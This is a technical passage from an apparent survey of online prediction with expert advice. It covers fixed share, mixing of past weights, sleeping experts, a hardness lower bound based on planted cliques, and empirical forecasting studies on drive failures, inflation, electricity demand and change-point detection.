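- *Decaying past* gives u_s a coefficient proportional to 1/(t − s), so recent rounds have more influence.

Suppose expert A holds nearly all the weight for 200 rounds and expert B for the next 200. Under uniform past, A's average past weight is about 1/2, so the share step gives A a weight of at least 0.0025. A must then outperform B by about 6 nats in total to catch up, compared with up to 12.2 nats under fixed share. An expert that never did well still has a tiny weight, so the forecaster loses little by protecting A.

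The regret bound follows from tracking the weight of whichever expert the benchmark currently names.

1. For an exp-concave loss, the forecaster's loss in round t exceeds expert i's loss by at most (1/η) ln(uₜ(i)/vₜ(i)), which measures how far the loss step raised that expert's weight.
2. While the benchmark stays with expert i, the next weight is at least 1 − α times uₜ(i). Adding up the rounds, the weights cancel, and each round leaves only ln(1/(1 − α)).
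3. When the benchmark returns to an expert it last used in round s, the new weight is at least ρ(s) u_s(i). The weights cancel again, and the return leaves ln(1/ρ(s)).
4. Each distinct expert therefore contributes its starting weight only once, which gives p ln N where fixed share has (k + 1) ln N.

With decaying past, the result is

regret ≤ (1/η) · [p ln N + (n − 1) · H(α*, α) + k ln((n − 1)(p − 1)/k) + k ln ln(en)]

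where α* = k/(n − 1) and H is the cross-entropy from the fixed-share bound. The second term is the usual one for the switch times. The third contains k ln((n − 1)/k), so it counts the switch times a second time, because the forecaster also has to find how far back the returning expert was last in use. Leaving out the last term, Bousquet and Warmuth show that the bound is at most twice the logarithm of the count. For uniform past, the last two terms become k ln(n − 1), which is larger when switches are frequent.

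The proof requires only that each new weight is at least ρ(s) u_s(i) for every past round s, so any other update with this property has the same bound. For example, the forecaster could take the largest of the terms ρ(s) u_s(i) for each expert instead of their sum, and then rescale the weights.

Uniform past takes little memory and computation, because the forecaster can keep a running average of the past weights next to the current ones, or 2N numbers in all. Decaying past cannot use a running average, because the coefficient on each past round's weights changes every round and at a different rate. The forecaster therefore has to store Nt weights in round t, which reaches ten million by the last round of the example, and the total computation again grows with the square of n.

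An approximation reduces the storage to order N log t by grouping past rounds into blocks whose lengths are powers of two and storing only the average weights in each block. Every round adds a block of length one. Whenever there are three blocks of the same length, the forecaster merges the two older ones into a block of twice the length. After 10,000 rounds there are at most 27 blocks, so the forecaster stores at most 27,000 weights instead of ten million. Every round in a block gets the block's smallest coefficient, which adds at most ln 2 per switch to the bound, or 35 nats in the example.

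### Experts that sleep and wake

Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth (2012) explain in *Putting Bayes to sleep* why the switch times count twice. Mixing past weights had worked well, but no one knew whether it was exponential weights under some prior, as fixed share is. Koolen and colleagues found the prior by using sleeping experts. They create a virtual expert for each combination of a real expert and a pattern of waking and sleeping. The rounds in which a virtual expert sleeps add nothing to its regret.

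A sequence with p distinct experts corresponds to p of these virtual experts, one for each real expert in the sequence, with exactly one awake in each round. A prior over the patterns of waking and sleeping determines the coefficients of the share step. The coefficient ρ(s) is the probability that a virtual expert awake in the next round was last awake in round s.

At each switch, one virtual expert falls asleep and another wakes up. The prior draws the experts' sleep patterns independently, so it assigns a separate small probability to each event, and the two logarithms add up. A prior over whole sequences would count the switch only once, but the forecaster would again need a weight for every pool.

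Koolen and colleagues also use a simple prior in which an awake expert falls asleep with one fixed probability and a sleeping expert wakes with another. For each of the N real experts, the forecaster needs only the total weights of its awake and sleeping versions. It therefore stores 2N numbers and does work proportional to N per round. In the example, the regret bound is 684 nats.

### One running average per expert

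Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, obtain the same linear cost by making the influence of past weights decay geometrically. Next to the weights v, the forecaster keeps a second list r, which starts with equal weights. After the loss step of each round it computes

new v = (1 − α) uₜ + α r

new r = (1 − θ) r + θ uₜ

where θ is a second rate between 0 and 1. Multiplying r by 1 − θ reduces the influence of all past rounds at once, so there is no need to store them separately. In the example the recommended θ is 0.0024, and a round's influence halves after about 290 rounds. At θ = 0 the list r never changes, and the method is fixed share.

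Robinson and Herbster prove that this is the same algorithm as the one with the waking and sleeping prior. The wake-up probability is θ and the probability of falling asleep is α. Their analysis gives a smaller bound for it, however. Writing H(x) for H(x, x), and with the best rates, the regret under logarithmic loss is at most

p ln N + (n − 1) · H(k/(n − 1)) + (p − 1)(n − 2) · H((k − p + 1)/((p − 1)(n − 2)))

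The last term is the second penalty, which now depends on the number of returns, k − p + 1, so the first switch to each expert adds nothing to it. If every switch leads to a new expert, the term is zero and the bound equals that of fixed share.

| Method | Numbers stored in round t | Bound with 1,000 experts (nats) | Bound with a million experts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | N | 667 | 1,019 |
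| Uniform past | 2N | 796 | 817 |
| Decaying past | Nt | 751 | 772 |
| Waking and sleeping prior, first analysis | 2N | 684 | 704 |
| Same method, Robinson and Herbster's analysis | 2N | 673 | 694 |
| Logarithm of the count | | 367 | 387 |

With 1,000 experts, fixed share has the smallest bound of any method in the table. Knowing that the sequence uses only three experts should lower the bound by almost 300 nats, but Robinson and Herbster's bound adds 7.0 nats for each return, which cancels the whole reduction. Naming one of 1,000 experts adds 6.9 nats, so their bound is smaller than fixed share's only when there are more than about 1,130 experts. Robinson and Herbster say that the improvement holds for every p up to k under mild assumptions on N, but for p = 50 in this example, N would have to be above 1.3 million.

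The bounds overstate the loss from returning to an expert that led for a long time. The proof counts only a returning expert's weight in the last round it was in use, although the average also includes all the earlier rounds. In the game where expert i always gives outcome i probability 1, if three experts take turns in segments of about 196 rounds, Robinson and Herbster's method loses about 400 nats over the 10,000 rounds, uniform past about 385, and fixed share 667. Uniform past has the largest bound of the three but the smallest loss here. The second term matters most for an expert that returns after only a few good rounds in the distant past.

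All the bounds in the table assume that the forecaster knows k and n, and the two for the waking and sleeping prior assume that it also knows p. Koolen and colleagues give a version of their method that needs none of these values because its sleeping and waking rates fall over time. In the example its bound is about 1,390 nats, twice the tuned bound, although they describe the two as remarkably close. Fixed share with a rate that falls as 1/t has a bound of 823 nats. Robinson and Herbster acknowledge that the best rates are unknown in practice and suggest combining copies of the algorithm with different rates.

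Their paper also gives a version that replaces sharing with projection. Each expert has a minimum weight, α times its entry in a running average like r. After the loss step, the forecaster raises every weight that is below its minimum and shrinks the others by a common factor. The shrinking can push more weights below their minimums, so the algorithm has to find the right set to raise. Robinson and Herbster do this in time of order N by repeatedly splitting the list of experts at its median, whereas sorting the list would take time of order N log N.

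The projected version has the same regret bound, and it moves less weight in total than sharing does when both start from the same weights and minimums. This is useful when the experts are stocks and the weights are an investor's holdings, because every change in the weights is a trade with a fee.

### A computational limit for continuous decisions

All these methods require a list of experts. In many problems, the forecaster instead chooses a point in a d-dimensional region, such as the d coefficients of a linear model. The benchmark is then a sequence that switches k times among p distinct points. Assos and colleagues studied this version in October 2026 and found that returns to earlier points are much harder to exploit.

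For exp-concave losses, the forecaster can guarantee low regret if computing time doesn't matter. It covers the region with a fine grid, treats each grid point as an expert and mixes past weights as before. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order d ln n, so the regret is of order pd + k, up to logarithmic factors. For a region of diameter 2, losses with slope at most 1, and 10,000 rounds, the grid can have up to 40,001ᵈ points, or about 10⁴⁶ in ten dimensions.

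The known polynomial-time method is pruned restarts of Online Newton Step, which learns the d coefficients again in every segment. Its regret is of order dk, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 dimensions, 1,000 switches and two distinct points, dk is 100,000, while pd + k is 1,200. Assos and colleagues prove that, if a conjecture about random hypergraphs is true, no polynomial-time method can close this gap completely.

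In the ordinary planted-clique problem, a random graph has V vertices, and each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Someone may have picked q vertices at random and joined every pair among them to form a clique. The task is to tell whether this happened. In a graph with a million vertices, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 40 vertices, so an exhaustive search can detect a slightly larger planted one. But all known polynomial-time methods need q to be of order √V, which is about 1,000 here.

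In a hypergraph of order r, random connections join groups of r vertices instead of pairs. A clique is a set in which every group of r is connected. Luo and Zhang (2020), in *Open Problem*, conjecture that no polynomial-time test can detect a planted clique whose size is V to a fixed power below 1/2. As evidence, they cite their own proofs that two families of algorithms fail in this range: a random search that changes the candidate clique step by step, and tests based on low-degree polynomials.

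The hypergraph conjecture is a stronger assumption than the graph conjecture. Luo and Zhang point out that fixing all but two vertices of each group turns a hypergraph into an ordinary graph, so a fast test for graphs would give one for hypergraphs. They tried several times to prove the converse but failed.

The evidence for ordinary graphs is older and broader. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, report that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time method for cliques smaller than order √V. Their algorithms lower the constant in front of √V, finding cliques of 0.33√V vertices in time about V^2.4 and cliques of 0.08√V vertices in about V^4.2, but the exponent keeps rising as the constant falls.

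Other hardness conjectures have recently failed. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) gives a faster algorithm for finding a clique of fixed size in any hypergraph, and notes that AI-powered work has refuted several central hardness hypotheses within weeks. This does not contradict the planted-clique conjecture, because the new algorithm cuts the exponent of exhaustive search by only a constant fraction, and the exponent still grows with the size of the clique. Still, a lower bound that depends on an unproved hardness assumption is less secure than it seemed a year earlier.

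**The lower bound.** Suppose the conjecture holds for every order r of at least 4. Then no polynomial-time forecaster, even a randomised one, can guarantee an expected regret below

(k√d)^(1 − o(1))

where o(1) stands for a quantity that goes to zero as the problem grows. More exactly, when k grows like a fixed power of d, no guarantee of the form kᵃdᵇ is possible if it grows more slowly than k√d by some power of d. The result already holds for two distinct points, for losses that are simple squares of one coordinate, and for games whose length is polynomial in d. When k and d are of the same order, it needs the conjecture only for r = 4.

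The proof turns a hypergraph into a prediction game, so that a good forecaster would serve as a clique detector. For r = 4, it works as follows:

1. Divide the vertices into four parts. The third part has d = q² vertices, and each stands for one coordinate of the forecaster's point.
2. Each pair of vertices from the first two parts gets a block of rounds. Within a block, there is one round for every pair of vertices from the third and fourth parts.
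3. In each round, the outcome is +1 if the four vertices are connected and −1 if they are not. The loss is (x − outcome)²/8, where x is the forecaster's value in the coordinate for that round.
4. Without a planted clique, every outcome is a fresh coin toss. No forecaster can then expect to beat the constant choice of 0, and the probability of beating it by a total of z is at most e⁻ᶻ.
5. With a planted clique, some blocks belong to two clique vertices. In those blocks, the outcomes for clique coordinates are +1 more often than −1. A sequence that plays a small positive value in these coordinates during these blocks, and 0 otherwise, beats the constant choice by a total of order q⁷/V².
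6. The forecaster's gain over the constant choice is the sequence's gain minus the forecaster's regret. If the regret is small, the forecaster has a large gain when there is a clique and almost never has one otherwise, so its gain reveals the clique.

The sequence uses only two points and switches on the order of q² times, so k and d are both of order q². For q just below √V, its gain q⁷/V² is close to d^(3/2), which is k√d. A forecaster with much lower regret would therefore contradict the conjecture. Hypergraphs of higher order give the bound for other ratios of k to d, because more of the vertices in a group can index blocks or coordinates. The central idea of the reduction came from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The three researchers strengthened the first bound by working further with the model and checked the final proof.

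The lower bound exceeds the pd + k of the unlimited method only when k is larger than about √d, which means more than about 100 switches in 10,000 dimensions. The bound also depends on the curvature of the losses. It does not apply to strongly convex losses, because pruned restarts already reach the best possible order, k, up to logarithmic factors.

For exp-concave losses, the lower bound on regret is k√d and the known efficient method achieves dk, a gap of a factor of √d. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 switches, these bounds are 10,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Assos and colleagues leave open where in this range the best polynomial-time regret lies, and which extra structure in the losses would let an efficient method benefit from returns to earlier experts.

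## What experiments and forecasting studies have found

The regret bounds cover the worst case and do not determine how much a forecaster gains from switching on real data. Plain exponential weights (fixed share with α = 0) and a plain average of the experts (α = 1) are useful baselines. A study that includes both can measure the gain from sharing weight separately from the gain from learning weights at all.

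### Hard-drive failures

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) tests both ends of this scale and several rates in between, using the daily drive records that the storage company Backblaze publishes. The records cover 504,624 drives of 99 models and 31,881 failures between April 2013 and June 2026.

The experts are statistical models of drive failure, ranging from one that assumes a constant failure rate to ones that treat each type of drive separately. Before each round, every expert gives a probability distribution for the number of failures of each drive model in the coming quarter or year. The loss is logarithmic and η is 1, so the bounds in nats apply directly. The quarterly game has 21 experts and 34 rounds, and the yearly game has 31 experts and nine rounds.

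Amer and Long play each game in two ways. The fleet version uses one set of weights for all drives and sums each expert's loss in a round over all drive models. The other version uses a separate set of weights for each drive model. The table gives the gain in nats over the best single expert in hindsight.

| Forecaster | Quarterly, fleet | Quarterly, per drive model | Yearly, fleet | Yearly, per drive model |
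|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights (α = 0) | −3 | +400 | −3 | +783 |
| Fixed share, α = 1/n | +394 | +1,786 | +518 | +1,841 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.25 | +415 | +1,886 | +522 | +1,879 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.5 | +419 | +1,877 | +525 | +1,906 |
| Plain average (α = 1) | +402 | +1,725 | +527 | +1,905 |
| Best sequence with three switches | +355 | | +523 | |
| Best expert in each round | +491 | | +556 | |

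In both fleet games, exponential weights finishes 3 nats behind the best single expert, close to its bound of ln N, which is 3.0 with 21 experts and 3.4 with 31. Fixed share with α = 1/n, which can be set without knowing the outcomes, finishes 394 and 518 nats ahead of the best single expert. In the quarterly game it also beats the best sequence with three switches by 39 nats, although its bound guarantees only that it finishes at most 24 nats behind. Fixed share competes with every switching sequence at once, so it also benefits from sequences that switch more often.

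But the plain average does almost as well. It gains 402 nats in the quarterly fleet game, where the best fixed-share rate gains 419. In the yearly fleet game, it beats every other rate. Amer and Long conclude that nearly all of the gain comes from mixing the experts and little from updating the weights.

The size of the rounds explains this result. Under equal weights, the forecaster gives each outcome at least 1/N of the probability that the best expert gave it. It therefore loses at most ln N more than the best expert of that round, or 30.9 nats over nine rounds with 31 experts. The actual shortfall is 29 nats. Each round covers a year of failures across the whole fleet, so the experts' losses differ by much more than ln N. On average, each year's best expert beats the best overall expert by 62 nats. Better weights could reduce the loss by at most 3.4 nats per year.

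For the same reason, bad experts do little harm. In the yearly game, 25 of the 31 experts finish at least 1,300 nats behind the best one. Their forecasts are too confident because they give only an expected count and ignore its uncertainty. These 25 experts hold 81% of the weight in the plain average, but including them adds at most ln(31/6) ≈ 1.6 nats of loss per round compared with averaging only the other six.

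A plain average would do much worse in a long game in which each round matters little. In the running example, its regret bound is 2,303 nats, compared with 45 for tuned fixed share. The quarterly game with separate weights for each drive model is closer to this case, because each round covers the failures of only one model. In that game, fixed share with α = 0.25 beats the plain average by 161 nats over 1,455 forecasts, or about 0.11 nats per forecast. In the yearly version, the best rate beats the average by only 9 nats.

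The best expert changes in these data. Nine experts are best in at least one of the 34 quarters, and the best expert overall leads in only eight. In the quarterly fleet game with α = 0.25, the experts that hold most of the weight also change, with one family of lifetime models ahead through 2021 and another from 2022 to 2025. Still, following whichever expert has the best record so far finishes 58 nats behind the best single expert in the quarterly game and 408 behind in the yearly one.

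Mixing also makes the forecasts less overconfident. The best single expert's 95% intervals contain the actual number of failures only 82% of the time in the quarterly game and 73% in the yearly one. Exponential weights reach 84% and 77%, fixed share with α = 0.25 reaches 91% and 88%, and the plain average reaches 91% and 90%. However, the plain average's central 50% intervals are too wide, containing 67% of outcomes in the quarterly game.

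Tuning α in hindsight hardly affects these comparisons. Amer and Long list results for the whole range of rates, and in the quarterly fleet game every rate from 1/34 to 0.75 comes within 25 nats of the best. Hindsight did help the experts, because Amer and Long used the test years while developing their lifetime models.

### Inflation before and after 2020

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, use fixed share on a problem where they expected the best forecast to change. They predict monthly consumer price inflation in the United Kingdom from one to 24 months ahead, with three experts:

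- SARIMA, a standard seasonal time-series model, uses only past inflation.
- A macro forecast applies gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, to a large set of economic series.
- A micro forecast applies the same method to statistics on the individual price changes behind the official index, such as the share of prices that didn't change.

A forecast for 12 months ahead can't be scored for 12 months, so the weights always lag. Chen and colleagues use a version of fixed share for delayed outcomes, by Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, which continues the share step through the months without news. If vᵢ is an expert's share after its latest scored forecast, its weight in a forecast h months ahead is

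(1 − α)^h · vᵢ + (1 − (1 − α)^h)/N

With α = 0.02, fixed-share weighting splits 2% of the total weight equally among the experts at a horizon of one month, 22% at 12 months and 38% at 24 months. At 24 months, every expert's weight must be between 0.13 and 0.74, whatever its record. Longer-horizon forecasts are therefore closer to a plain average of the experts' forecasts.

The table compares the forecasts' mean absolute errors with SARIMA's.

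| Forecast | 2015 to 2019 | 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro alone | worse at all 24 horizons | better at 23 horizons, by up to about 40% |
| Macro alone | worse at all 24 horizons | better at 19 horizons |
| Fixed share over all three | average gap of 1.2%, never more than 9% worse | better at all 24 horizons, by 16% on average |

Neither machine-learning forecast was worth using alone before 2020, but the combination lost little by including them. When inflation became volatile, the combination improved on SARIMA at every horizon. A tracking method should produce this pattern. The combination also beat a single boosted-tree model trained on all the inputs, by an average of 19.8 percentage points of error in the first period and 4.1 in the second, although the single model was better at the four longest horizons after 2020.

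These comparisons don't isolate the gain from switching, because a plain average of the three forecasts would also have reduced the error somewhat in the second period. The weights suggest that the gain depends on the forecast horizon. For forecasts six months ahead, the average weight on the micro forecast roughly doubles after 2020, from 0.21 to 0.41. For forecasts twelve months ahead, it rises only from 0.32 to 0.36, staying within 0.03 of the one third that a plain average would give.

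Chen and colleagues fixed η at 0.5 and the switching rate α at 0.02, or about four switches in the 215 months from January 2007 to November 2024. As a check, they also chose η each month from neighbouring values according to recent errors, and the average error changed by less than 0.3% in both periods. Other rules for adapting η did poorly.

The choice of experts used more hindsight. Chen and colleagues add an expert to the pool only if a statistical test shows that it beat the experts already chosen, either over the whole sample or during a stretch of 6 to 12 months. The tests use all 215 months, including both periods in the table. A forecaster working in 2015 could not have known that the micro forecast would pass, because its clear successes came after 2020.

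The theoretical guarantee is too weak to explain the result. For losses between 0 and 1, three experts, four switches and these settings, the fixed-share bound is about 64 over 215 monthly rounds, or 0.30 per month, even if outcomes arrive without delay. Delay adds a term that grows with the forecast horizon.

### Correcting a forecast without making it worse

Plain exponential weights already has a suitable guarantee when the goal is only to do about as well as one particular expert. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem of this kind, in which an organisation has a forecasting model that it can't retrain and wants to correct the model's errors without the risk of making them worse.

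The three experts are the original forecast, a correction fitted once on past data, and a correction that keeps learning from recent errors. Relying on a single correction can make forecasts worse. With one base model, a different correction fitted on data held out from the model's training reduced the error by 7.5% on one benchmark but increased it by 5.2% on another.

Kim and colleagues combine the three with plain exponential weights, which they update only after an outcome arrives. Across seven benchmarks and four base models, the combination was at most 0.15% worse than the original forecast and up to 11.5% better.

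Exponential weights keeps most of the weight on a strong base model but can move nearly all of it to a correction when the base model is weak. If the same expert then stays ahead, fixed share has no switch to track.

Kim and colleagues also apply their method to the electricity demand forecasts that grid operators publish a day ahead for seven European zones. The combination reduced the mean squared error in all seven, by from almost nothing to 57%. Where the published forecast was already accurate, the correction fitted on held-out data raised the error by 102% when used alone, and the learning correction raised it by 85%. The fitted correction in the combination made no benchmark case worse, but used alone it raised the error in three zones. Kim and colleagues name a 2013 study by Devaine and colleagues as the closest precedent. It applied fixed share to forecasting electricity load one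 day ahead, and used the sleeping-experts method because some of its experts made forecasts only under the conditions they were designed for.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis from the broader literature, by Claeskens and colleagues, that explains why learned weights often fail to beat equal ones when the forecasts are single numbers. A weight estimated from past errors is uncertain, which adds to the squared error roughly the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts being combined. If the estimated weight is typically off by 0.2 and two temperature forecasts typically differ by 2 degrees, the extra error is about 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 squared degrees. Equal weights avoid this error, so learned weights do better only if the experts' accuracy differs enough to make up for it.

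But combining forecasts doesn't always help. A reexamination of the M3 forecasting competition, also cited by Kim and colleagues, found that the competition's one combined forecast beat two of its three components only a little more than half the time.

### Learning from the wrong losses

The quality of the weights depends on the data used to compute the losses. Grid operators publish a provisional figure for electricity demand quickly and a settled one months later. When Kim and colleagues trained the corrections and weights on the provisional figures, the combination improved the forecast in all seven zones when measured against those figures, but in only four when measured against the settled ones. Training on the settled figures restored the improvement in all seven zones, even when those figures arrived 30 days late.

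No weighting scheme could have fixed the mismatch. If all the experts are biased in the same direction, so is every weighted average of them, and a regret bound compares the forecaster only with sequences of those experts. The fixed-share bound in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) has separate parts for the regret of the weighting and for the gap between an outside benchmark and the closest expert in the pool.

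The method's experts are ways of producing prediction intervals, and its guarantee covers every stretch of rounds. For a stretch of m rounds, the sharing rate that minimises the relevant part of the bound is 1/(2m), or 0.005 for 100 rounds. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, is a simpler way to keep intervals accurate under change. It uses no experts, and it widens the interval after an outcome falls outside it and narrows it after one falls inside.

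Kim and colleagues applied Gibbs and Candès's method to their combined forecast and scored the resulting intervals, penalising both width and missed outcomes. The adaptive intervals scored better than intervals with a width fixed in advance in 13 of 14 benchmark cases and in all seven electricity zones, although they were wider on the benchmarks.

*Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) uses fixed share to choose how many past observations a portfolio rule should learn from. Each expert is a window length. Because acting on a forecast costs money, the method adds trading costs to each expert's loss before updating the weights, so a window that predicts well but requires constant trading loses weight.

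### Using the gap to detect a change

After a change in the data, fixed share incurs much less loss than exponential weights. In *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts*, Markovich and Puchkin (2024) use this difference to detect changes. They run both methods on the same data and report a change as soon as the total loss of exponential weights exceeds that of fixed share by more than a threshold.

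In the earlier example, where experts A and B swap roles after round 10, fixed share with α = 0.05 is about 0.2 nats behind after ten rounds and draws level in round 11. It leads by 1.0 nats after round 12, 2.9 after round 13 and 5.0 after round 14. A threshold of 2 nats would raise the alarm three rounds after the swap.

Markovich and Puchkin prove a similar contrast for their method. With high probability, the difference stays below a bound of order (ln τ)³ before a change, where τ is the number of rounds up to the change. Afterwards it grows every round while exponential weights is still fitted to the old data. In an experiment with artificial Gaussian data, the difference before the change stayed very close to zero, far below the proved bound.

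Markovich and Puchkin's main test on real data uses readings from a phone's motion sensor, recorded while its owner switched between activities. After thinning to one reading per second, the series has more than 3,000 readings and 16 changes of activity. They used nine of the changes for training and seven for testing. They compared fixed share with a version of their method that uses Hazan and Seshadhri's restarts, and with three detectors that don't use expert weights.

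| Method | False alarms | Average delay in readings | Spread of the delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 1 | 15.4 | 10.4 |
| Restarts (Hazan and Seshadhri) | 1 | 16.3 | 20.2 |
| FALCON | 1 | 18.4 | 7.9 |
| KLIEP | 1 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Kernel detector | 2 | 25.9 | 13.7 |

Fixed share has the shortest average delay, but seven changes are too few to separate the leading methods. Its lead over restarts is less than one reading, while the uncertainty in the restart method's average alone is about eight readings. The two methods differ more clearly in consistency, with delays varying about twice as much under restarts. Markovich and Puchkin tuned the parameters of the two methods separately.

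### Computing time

Every possible vector of coefficients is an expert in this detector. For the motion data, a vector has six entries, one for each of the sensor's three axes and one for each axis squared. Fixed share can't keep a separate weight for every vector, so Markovich and Puchkin combine copies of exponential weights, one started in each round, each with a closed formula for its prediction. They compared their method with Hazan and Seshadhri's full restart method, without pruning, so that both would require similar computation.

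The computation is reported as an operation count, not a measured time. With a constant learning rate, the method takes on the order of d³n² operations for d coefficients and n rounds. If the learning rate changes during the game, the method has to recompute old totals in every round, and the count rises to order d³n³. For six coefficients and 3,000 rounds, the counts are about 2 billion and 6 trillion, ignoring constant factors. At a billion operations per second, the first would take about two seconds and the second more than an hour and a half.

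Updating the weights takes almost no time when there are few experts. In the inflation study, three experts, 24 horizons and 215 months require about 15,000 weight updates. Fitting the boosted trees takes much more computation. Chen and colleagues fit them with 49 different settings for each horizon and month, or about 250,000 fits for each of the two machine-learning forecasts. Starting a fresh copy of every expert each month would multiply this number, but their experts already discard old data because each fit uses at most the latest 120 months.
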